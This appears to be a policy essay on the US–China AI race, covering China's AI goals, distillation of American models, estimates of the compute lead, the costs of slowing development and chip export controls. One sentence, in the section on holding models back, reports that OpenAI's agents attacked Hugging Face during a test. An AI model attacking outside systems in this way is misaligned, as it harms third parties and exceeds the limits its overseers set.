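People drew opposite lessons from R1. Amodei argued within days that it made controls on chip exports more important, because limited compute was still holding China back. Opponents of the controls could answer that DeepSeek had done well despite them. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead was, and asked for relief from state AI laws. A narrow lead can support either policy, since the United States can widen it by slowing Chinese companies or by regulating its own less.

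A wide lead doesn't settle the dispute either, because it can suggest that controls are working and should stay, or that America has room to regulate. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that the country would feel more comfortable about pacing if it tightened its controls first. She thinks many people are still reacting to the shock of January 2025, and either suspect that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture or count Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier models.

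Better measurement has not settled the argument. Trump's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". His figure was about right, but someone who wanted to regulate could use it to argue that a delay of a few weeks would still leave America ahead.

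Kimi K3 revived the dispute. Axios warned that stricter safety rules could slow American laboratories as China sped up, while looser rules could allow dangerous models to be released. El Financiero reported that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, which American companies using them would probably resent. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a Chinese model.

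The original Sputnik moment led to a major policy based on a wrong estimate. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the United States had about ten missiles for every Soviet one, but it still built hundreds more.

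Estimates can also be too reassuring. In 1949, shortly before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence thought the bomb was probably about four years away. So the missile gap is a reason to check alarming figures, but not to assume they are always wrong.

Checking is easier today in one respect, because Americans can download most Chinese models and test them within days, whereas they needed satellites to count Soviet missiles. A mistake as large as the missile gap is therefore unlikely to last long. But if laboratories increasingly keep their best models private and use them to help build the next ones, public tests will reveal less about who is ahead.

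## Is China racing towards the same goal?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to build superintelligence. Its published plans are mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. But some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, and the armed forces want AI for their own reasons. The government's plans may not show what the companies are attempting, and treating all three as a single actor may make Beijing seem more set on superintelligence than it is.

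### What the government wants

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the plan aimed for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These aims are competitive, but China could achieve them all without building AGI.

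The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in 2025, is more plainly about using AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. One of its six areas is science and technology, including automated research and engineering. That could eventually include research on AI itself, so a policy of spreading AI does not rule out the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner expects.

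Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, not AGI. Chan said China is racing to make models cheaper, get more people using them, and put AI into physical machines. The latest five-year plan prioritizes robotics, and the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

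Spending fits this picture. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much in a year as Alibaba.

But China may be playing down goals that it lacks the chips to pursue. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment to its constraints, which are due largely to American export controls. Chhabra similarly told the Senate that the Communist Party was "playing the cards it has". If they are right, Beijing's priorities could change once it has enough chips.

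Chip shortages can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 plan already emphasised using AI in industry and public services, five years before the main controls on AI chips. But far fewer people in 2017 thought AGI might be close, so the plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would want if they came to believe AGI was close. Chan thinks both the constraints and Beijing's own priorities matter.

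The Chinese effort he does compare to the Manhattan Project is the drive to make advanced chips without foreign help. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. This effort doesn't reveal much about the ultimate goal, because China would need the chips whether it wanted to run AI across its economy or attempt superintelligence.

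### What the companies and the armed forces want

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to ASI at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. In the first stage, AI learns from human knowledge. In the second, it uses tools and acts in the world to assist people. In the third, it learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses humans. Wu treated AGI as nearly certain and as only a starting point. DeepSeek also says its goal is AGI, but Chan thinks the Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficiency and adoption.

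Wu sells cloud computing, so predicting that everyone will need far more of it is also good marketing. But American executives such as Sam Altman have similar motives, and few people conclude that they aren't really trying to build AGI, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss Wu for his.

Comparing the Chinese government's plans with American companies' ambitions is also misleading, because the American government isn't building AGI either. Some companies in both countries say they want AGI, and the American ones have much more compute. A careless Chinese laboratory could cause a disaster whether or not the Chinese government shared its ambitions. The government's attitude matters because only the government could pool several companies' chips for one project or order all of them to stop.

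Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. That gives Taiwan good reason to worry. But most armies want better drones, targeting and cyber weapons without any plan for superintelligence. Outsiders also know less about military projects than about company products, so the lack of public evidence for a military superintelligence programme is only mildly reassuring.

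### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes the specific claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, not that the two countries compete. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some people who tell this story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat because it suits them.

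Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when American technology and defence circles seized on China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. If so, they treated a largely industrial plan as evidence of a race to a technology the plan did not require. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of similar certainty and compares its policy papers and Amodei's essays to religious dogma held despite contrary evidence.

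The fiction that China is racing is dangerous because acting on it could make it true. American officials who believe it may cut off China's supply of chips and speed up their own projects. Chinese officials may then conclude that the United States intends to hold their country back, and start a crash programme of their own. Americans would cite that programme as proof that they were right.

Something like this has already happened with chips. Chan says the controls imposed by the first Trump administration and then by Joe Biden alarmed the Chinese state and led it to make self-sufficiency a priority. China had wanted a world-class chip industry since at least 2014, but the United States made that goal much more urgent, and it could do the same for superintelligence.

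The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that nobody outside the Chinese leadership can see its intentions. Even Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, judge by its public behaviour. Intentions can also change quickly. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China call Anthropic's Mythos model a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that it shocked them as DeepSeek's R1 had shocked Americans. If Chinese leaders came to think that the next such model might be decisive, they could change course without waiting for another five-year plan.

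They would still need the chips, which take years to produce in large numbers. A new decision in Beijing could go unnoticed for months, but a serious attempt to overtake the United States would probably require a great deal of hardware, electricity and people. So the reply is a good argument for watching China closely, but a weaker one for assuming that the race has begun, because that assumption may help to start one.

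### Does China develop AI without restrictions?

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, although some opponents of American regulation describe it as a rival with no rules to slow it down. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must prevent it from producing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the government. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. *Китай отговори* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Vesti, adds that China has built AI oversight into its cybersecurity law.

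These rules slow companies down and restrict what they can sell, which is good evidence against the claim that Chinese companies can do as they please. But the 2023 rules don't cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, and they don't limit how capable a model can be. A laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. The rules are therefore poor evidence that Beijing would stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence.

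The rules mostly reflect the Party's fear of losing political control. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he was especially worried about "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society. He also warned that AI is getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing software to exploit them. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to control such risks to be set up quickly.

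Chen's worries could lead China either to race or to slow down. A government that fears AI might weaken its authority has a strong reason not to build something it can't control, but it also has a reason to want better AI than its enemies. Chen wrote mainly about hostile people using AI, which makes racing easier to imagine, but the Party would lose power just as surely if it lost control of an AI system.

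Abroad, China presents itself as a champion of cooperation. *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), from China's foreign ministry, lists the country's main proposals as President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and a later action plan. The 2023 initiative includes calls to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to their risk. It also asserts every country's equal right to develop AI, and it proposes no limit on capabilities. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Xi wants a governance framework among developing countries and promotes China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

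This suits China, which is short of chips and gives away good models. It would gain from rules that protected access to technology and lose from rules that kept American companies in the lead. The proposals may still be sincere, but accepting them would commit China to much less than agreeing to slow down would. According to Vesti, Beijing treats regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and is not yet willing to accept outside limits on development.

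### How did China respond to the calls to slow down?

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about Amodei's essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, WYSO reports. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treats the official response as a refusal. That is reasonable, but Guo condemned the tone of the American warnings without saying whether China would accept equal limits on both countries. He had good reason not to rule anything out, because Xi and Trump were due to meet ten days later.

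The Commerce Ministry was blunter, accusing the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the ministry's remarks as an answer to Amodei. WYSO instead connects them to an American government warning, issued days before the essay, that Chinese developers were distilling American models. If WYSO is right, the ministry was defending Chinese companies against that accusation and had not taken a position on slowing down.

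State media went much further. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance. The editorial also claimed that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributes both the playbook phrase and Guo's word "fearmongering" to Beijing. Global Times editorials are a useful guide to what the authorities will tolerate or encourage, but they don't commit the government to anything.

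Among the commentators Global Times interviewed, Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips and computing power. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

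Americans who oppose unilateral restraint say much the same about China. Ma's prediction soon looked too sweeping, since OpenAI shelved a model later that month and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. But a six-week delay won't persuade someone who thinks the purpose of slowing down is to keep China behind, particularly when Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by WYSO, thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute.

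### What would a Chinese race to ASI look like?

Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If Beijing began a serious race to ASI, it would probably bar leading laboratories from publishing their methods and releasing their best models, and restrict their researchers' travel. In July, however, Moonshot AI let anyone download Kimi K3. A laboratory could still release one model while hiding a better one, so open releases are reassuring only if outsiders have some idea of how it uses the rest of its compute.

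China's approach may be changing. Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China* cites a Financial Times report from July 2026 that Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop the West acquiring China's advanced technologies and top start-ups. This could be the start of wartime secrecy, or an ordinary attempt to stop foreigners from buying the country's best companies. The United States also restricts technology exports and foreign investment.

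If the Chinese government took AI chips away from profitable businesses and gave them to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs, that would be stronger evidence of a race than a minister's speech about AGI. Unlike a speech, it would contradict the AI Plus strategy, because the government would be giving up some of the economic benefits of AI to reach the frontier. Sudden military control of a leading laboratory, or the disappearance of its researchers from international conferences, would strengthen the case.

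American companies already show some of these signs. They keep their best models closed and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese official who inferred a single national plan from all this would make the same mistake as an American who read Wu's roadmap as government policy.

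## Would slowing down alone hand the lead to China?

A modest slowdown by American laboratories alone would probably not hand the lead to China. They could test their models for longer, release them later or do somewhat less research without losing their whole lead, partly because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models. A complete halt would be much riskier if China did not match it for a year or more. The estimates behind these judgements are rough, and several depend on one calculation by the think tank IFP.

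In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, replied that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). AEI cited Eddie Wu's roadmap to artificial superintelligence and Alibaba's $53 billion of investment as evidence that China would carry on. Wu had presented his roadmap before the call for a ban, so it was not a response to the call, but it does show that he wanted to build superintelligence.

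An earlier AEI piece, *Stop the AI Pause*, warns that rivals may cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own weapons program. This is good evidence that rivals may cheat, but weaker evidence that cheating helps them, since the weapons did not keep the Soviet Union from losing the Cold War.

In September 2026, two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) argued that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place, because China could still build a dangerous system and Americans would suffer the consequences without any say in how it was built. David Sacks has applied the argument to much milder measures. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than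 Before*, he took the Chinese model Kimi K3 as proof that the United States must not slow down through excessive regulation.

The argument assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep the same pace whatever American ones did. Even then, a seven-month lead would last 14 months if American laboratories worked at half speed, and seven months if they stopped. But the assumption is doubtful, and "slowing down" can mean at least four different policies:

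- Reporting and testing duties make developers disclose risks or test a model before releasing it. They take up staff time, but work on the next model can continue.
- Delayed release keeps a finished model from the public for some months. The developer loses sales but can go on with its research.
- A cap on research compute limits the chips a laboratory can use to develop new models, so it slows progress itself.
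- A full halt stops a defined kind of development altogether.

AEI and ITIF objected to a halt, so their argument has little bearing on a rule that makes a company publish its test results.

### What do safety rules cost?

Few good figures exist for what safety rules cost frontier developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". By comparison, it puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one in late 2025 and estimates that this was worth a lead of one to two years.

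A rough calculation suggests that paperwork is not the main cost. A rule that required a company to hire 100 more people at $1 million each would cost it $100 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, so the rule would cost each of them less than 0.1 per cent of that. It would take a far larger share of a small start-up's budget.

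Delays matter more to a company in a race, but Miles Brundage found that external tests typically took a few days or weeks in 2025, so even a legal minimum of a month would use up only a small part of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how alarm about Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to go beyond testing and create what amounted to prior approval for frontier models. The American lead over China nevertheless seemed to widen that autumn. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that any such rule would be ruinous, though it doesn't prove that prior approval is harmless, because Washington was tightening chip controls and American companies were fighting distillation at the same time.

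Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts a figure on one safety-related cost, reporting that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue because of its defences against distillation. Anthropic chose those defences partly to protect its own business, though, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a legal duty. If Parrack is right that accidents and forced pauses delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, a rule that prevented one such accident could also save more time than it takes to follow.

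### How drafting works

Distillation is the clearest way for Chinese companies to use American companies' work to keep up with them. American companies improve their best models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve hard problems and training rewards its successes. According to Hindustan Times, this and related techniques take more than half of American companies' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Once a model has learned to solve the problems, another company can train its own model on the answers, which takes far less compute.

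In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Matching a frontier model takes much more data, but Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) points out that a company can also choose its questions to target the skills its own model lacks.

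Followers can benefit from the leaders' work in ways other than distillation. American laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks for a model to attempt. ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly argues that a laboratory can be months behind because it got the data later, without being any worse at research. Followers also avoid dead ends by reading about techniques that worked, stealing them, or hiring people who know about them.

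Copying the leaders makes it easier to catch up with them than to overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three things a laboratory with less compute can do: improve its algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models' output, which is called distillation. Only the first gives it a chance of getting ahead. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly saying that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass them. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of the ban, which suggests that distillation substantially helps the companies that still use it.

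### How much of China's progress comes from drafting?

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as it is now, if it couldn't follow American models. The estimate builds on IFP's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. From limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, IFP estimated that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that following American models reduces it by slightly more in total, because distillation is only one way to follow them.

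A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, a 13-month lead implies about three and a quarter months per doubling. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would be worth about 11 months and a fivefold one between seven and eight. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for a tenfold advantage, while AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives three to six months for a fivefold one. IFP's figure therefore falls in the middle of a wide range.

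The compute ratio is just as uncertain. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute advantage at 3.5-fold. At IFP's rate, that would account for about six months, or nearly all of the observed gap, and leave very little for distillation to explain.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of distillation and release explains China's steady lag of a few months better than independent innovation does. But the lag would also be steady if compute grew at the same rate in both countries. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks people have oversold distillation. He accepts that it is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise judges the effect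 of the campaigns Anthropic reported very mixed.

Events since American companies strengthened their defences against distillation are more informative. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which an unnamed source attributed partly to the defences. Moonshot slowed down too, although it has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan said the defences are likely to affect some laboratories' intermediate releases first, since those rely on the later stages of training. He said a loss of compute would do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models. Distillation is therefore probably worth some months to China, but the figure of 6.5 months is an informed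 guess.

### Holding models back or capping compute

Delaying release could preserve the American lead or even widen it. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese laboratory that learns from it catches up in August. If the Americans instead held the model back until July, the Chinese laboratory would have six months less to learn from it. By ChinaTalk's figures, it would need until February or March of the following year to catch up without seeing the model at all. Access from July would let it catch up sooner, but probably still later than August. The American lead would then have grown, though the public might conclude that it had shrunk because the Chinese equivalent appeared only a few months after the American release.

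Delaying release has drawbacks. Leavy fears that American restrictions would help China become the supplier on which other countries build, and notes that people downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose some revenue from delays but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. Delaying release also does little to address worries about losing control of AI, because the laboratory still has the model and can use it to build the next one. Agents can also do harm when no customer is involved, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

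A cap on research compute slows the development of dangerous abilities, so it improves safety more but also shrinks the lead more. Giving up half its compute sets a laboratory back by only one doubling, which is less than a full step up in capability, because each step takes several times more compute than the last. The table extends IFP's estimate to show where the lead, in months, might eventually settle if China didn't slow down voluntarily. It gives two results, one assuming that distillation recovers half of the lead that compute provides and the other assuming that it always recovers 6.5 months.

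| American research compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 to 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cut by half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Cut by three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Distillation seems more likely to recover a share of the lead, because a laboratory has less to learn from a rival as it catches up. ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it looks reasonable for a 50% cut, but for a 75% cut it depends on an untested assumption.

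A full halt would eventually erase any American lead. Chinese laboratories might match the latest American releases in six or seven months. Their progress would then slow because they would have no new American work to follow, but American laboratories would not be advancing at all. AEI and ITIF's argument is strongest on this point.

### Can the United States afford to pace?

Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether it is compatible with national security. He would cap the compute that laboratories use for research but let them keep selling and using AI. He thinks America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in models.

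Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the rival's speed with about 29 per cent of its compute. With 57 per cent, twice what the rival uses, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would grow. The rest could go to safety research, serving customers and security against spies. Parrack counts the extra time for security as a major benefit, since a lead that China can steal is not worth much.

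The United States could also run far more AI than China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has half a unit left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American laboratories each matched the Chinese research effort, the United States would still have 15 times as much. Parrack expects this advantage to provide several AI defenders for every attacker in a cyber conflict.

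This argument is strongest if AI is like a workforce, where the number of workers matters. It is less reassuring to someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, since 17 copies of a weaker model may not be able to do what one better model can.

Some of the people closest to IFP's work are also more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. They would press companies only past that point to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly.

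### What could go wrong?

American companies may already have made China's progress less dependent on their own by making their models harder to distil. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these defences last, holding back a model will do less to slow China, because Chinese laboratories would have learned little from it anyway. But the American lead should also grow towards the 13 months that IFP attributes to compute, so the United States could cap compute with less risk of falling behind.

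The defences may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them, and it can count only the harvesting it detects. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skills, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and can test whether the code works. China seems to have learned most from US models in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

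China could also pool its compute in a single project. If its leading laboratory has a fifth of the country's total, which is only an assumption, the project would have five times as much compute as that laboratory. It would also have over 40 per cent more than the leading American laboratory, if Parrack's ratio is right. The United States would still have nine times as much compute as China overall, but divided among competitors. Pooling would be expensive because it would take chips from profitable businesses, and some of the best chips are abroad, outside Beijing's control. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that clusters rented abroad make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

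Parrack's case also depends on chip controls. At IFP's rate, if smuggling or weak enforcement doubled China's compute, the United States would lose as much of its lead as if it had halved its own compute. If both happened, the United States would be in the bottom row of the table. The leaks are already large. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

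The most serious objection is that AI might soon speed up its own development so much that a lead of weeks becomes decisive. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes that both sides have equally good AI. If a Chinese laboratory built a system that doubled its research speed while its paced American rival had nothing similar, the doubling would more than cancel the American advantage. But automated researchers run on chips, so the American advantage in compute would matter more as they took over the work. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at some Chinese laboratories suspect self-improving AI will require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

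How much a slowdown would reduce the lead over China therefore depends heavily on when it happens. More compute could probably make up for a delay of a few months well before AI can do its own research, but might not if the delay came just as AI gained that ability. That is also, however, when a laboratory would most need time to check that it could still control the system it had built.

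## Do controls on chips and models make room to slow down or speed up the race?

Chip controls have probably given the United States some room to slow down. But the newest ones may add only a month or two to its lead unless they disrupt China's largest training runs. The controls have also spurred China to make its own chips, which will weaken the controls over time. So far there is little sign that they have pushed Beijing into a race for superintelligence or stopped it from discussing AI safety with Washington.

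People who disagree about racing often agree about controls. Those who want to race think having less compute will make it harder for China to catch up. Amodei wants American laboratories to spend the extra months this gives them on safety. Critics answer that a government won't believe a rival's offers of mutual restraint while that rival is trying to deny it chips, which is another example of the security dilemma.

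### How the controls work

An American company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS can judge each application on its merits, or start from a "presumption of denial" and refuse nearly all of them. The rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise they would not cover most of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

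The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips, but left older chips alone. It tightened the rules a year later and described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. A laboratory that can't import chips runs short within months. The equipment controls work more slowly, by making Chinese factories fall further behind with each generation of chips.

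The official reasons for the controls had little to do with making time for safety. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes BIS as saying that the controls would restrict China's ability to produce advanced weapons, to improve its military planning and to abuse human rights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said America used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. A Chinese official who read Sullivan's statement would have reason to think good behaviour would not get the controls lifted.

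Some chipmaking equipment has also reached China despite the controls. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending about $126 million of chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted company in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026).

### From Biden's limits to Trump's sales

Chinese companies could avoid the 2022 controls by renting chips in other countries. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

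That month, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule exempted 18 allies and partners and let many other countries buy chips up to a cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Nvidia complained in a blog post, quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), that the rule would squander America's technological advantage and do nothing for the country's security.

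The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. But it kept the controls on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS also warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking American export rules.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended selling allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. It also recommended enforcing export controls on China more strictly, including by exploring ways to check where advanced chips are, and adding new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

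Sales to China did not fully fit this plan. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier controls. Trump's administration banned its export to China, then reversed the ban in July and demanded 15 per cent of the revenue. Alleyne (2025) reports in *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China* that Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

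In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Instead of presuming denial, BIS would consider each application if the seller met certain conditions:

- Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
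- China can receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

These conditions protect American supply better than they limit Chinese AI. The volume cap depends on how many H200s Americans have bought, so it could still allow China a great many. But Chinese buyers had not taken any by mid-May, according to Semafor's *Nvidia’s Huang a ‘bargaining chip’ in China*.

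### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the United States should sell China chips so that American technology becomes the world standard. He reasoned that Chinese engineers who build their software around Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch, while Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. Nvidia could also spend its Chinese revenue on research. The administration accepted at least part of this argument. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

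The obvious objection to selling chips to create dependence is that a chip gives a Chinese laboratory more compute immediately, whereas the United States benefits from the dependence only later, if it threatens to cut off supply. Cutting off supply would also discourage the buyer from depending on American chips again. Beijing had already learned this from the H20, so its reluctance to let companies buy American chips is not surprising, and the United States cannot create dependence without willing buyers.

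Beijing's reluctance is also a problem for some critics of the controls. If China pursues self-sufficiency even when Washington offers it good chips, refusing to sell them may add little to its motivation. The critics can answer that the earlier controls made China reluctant, and Kyle Chan's account of how those controls alarmed Beijing supports them. But selling H200s now would not necessarily undo the damage.

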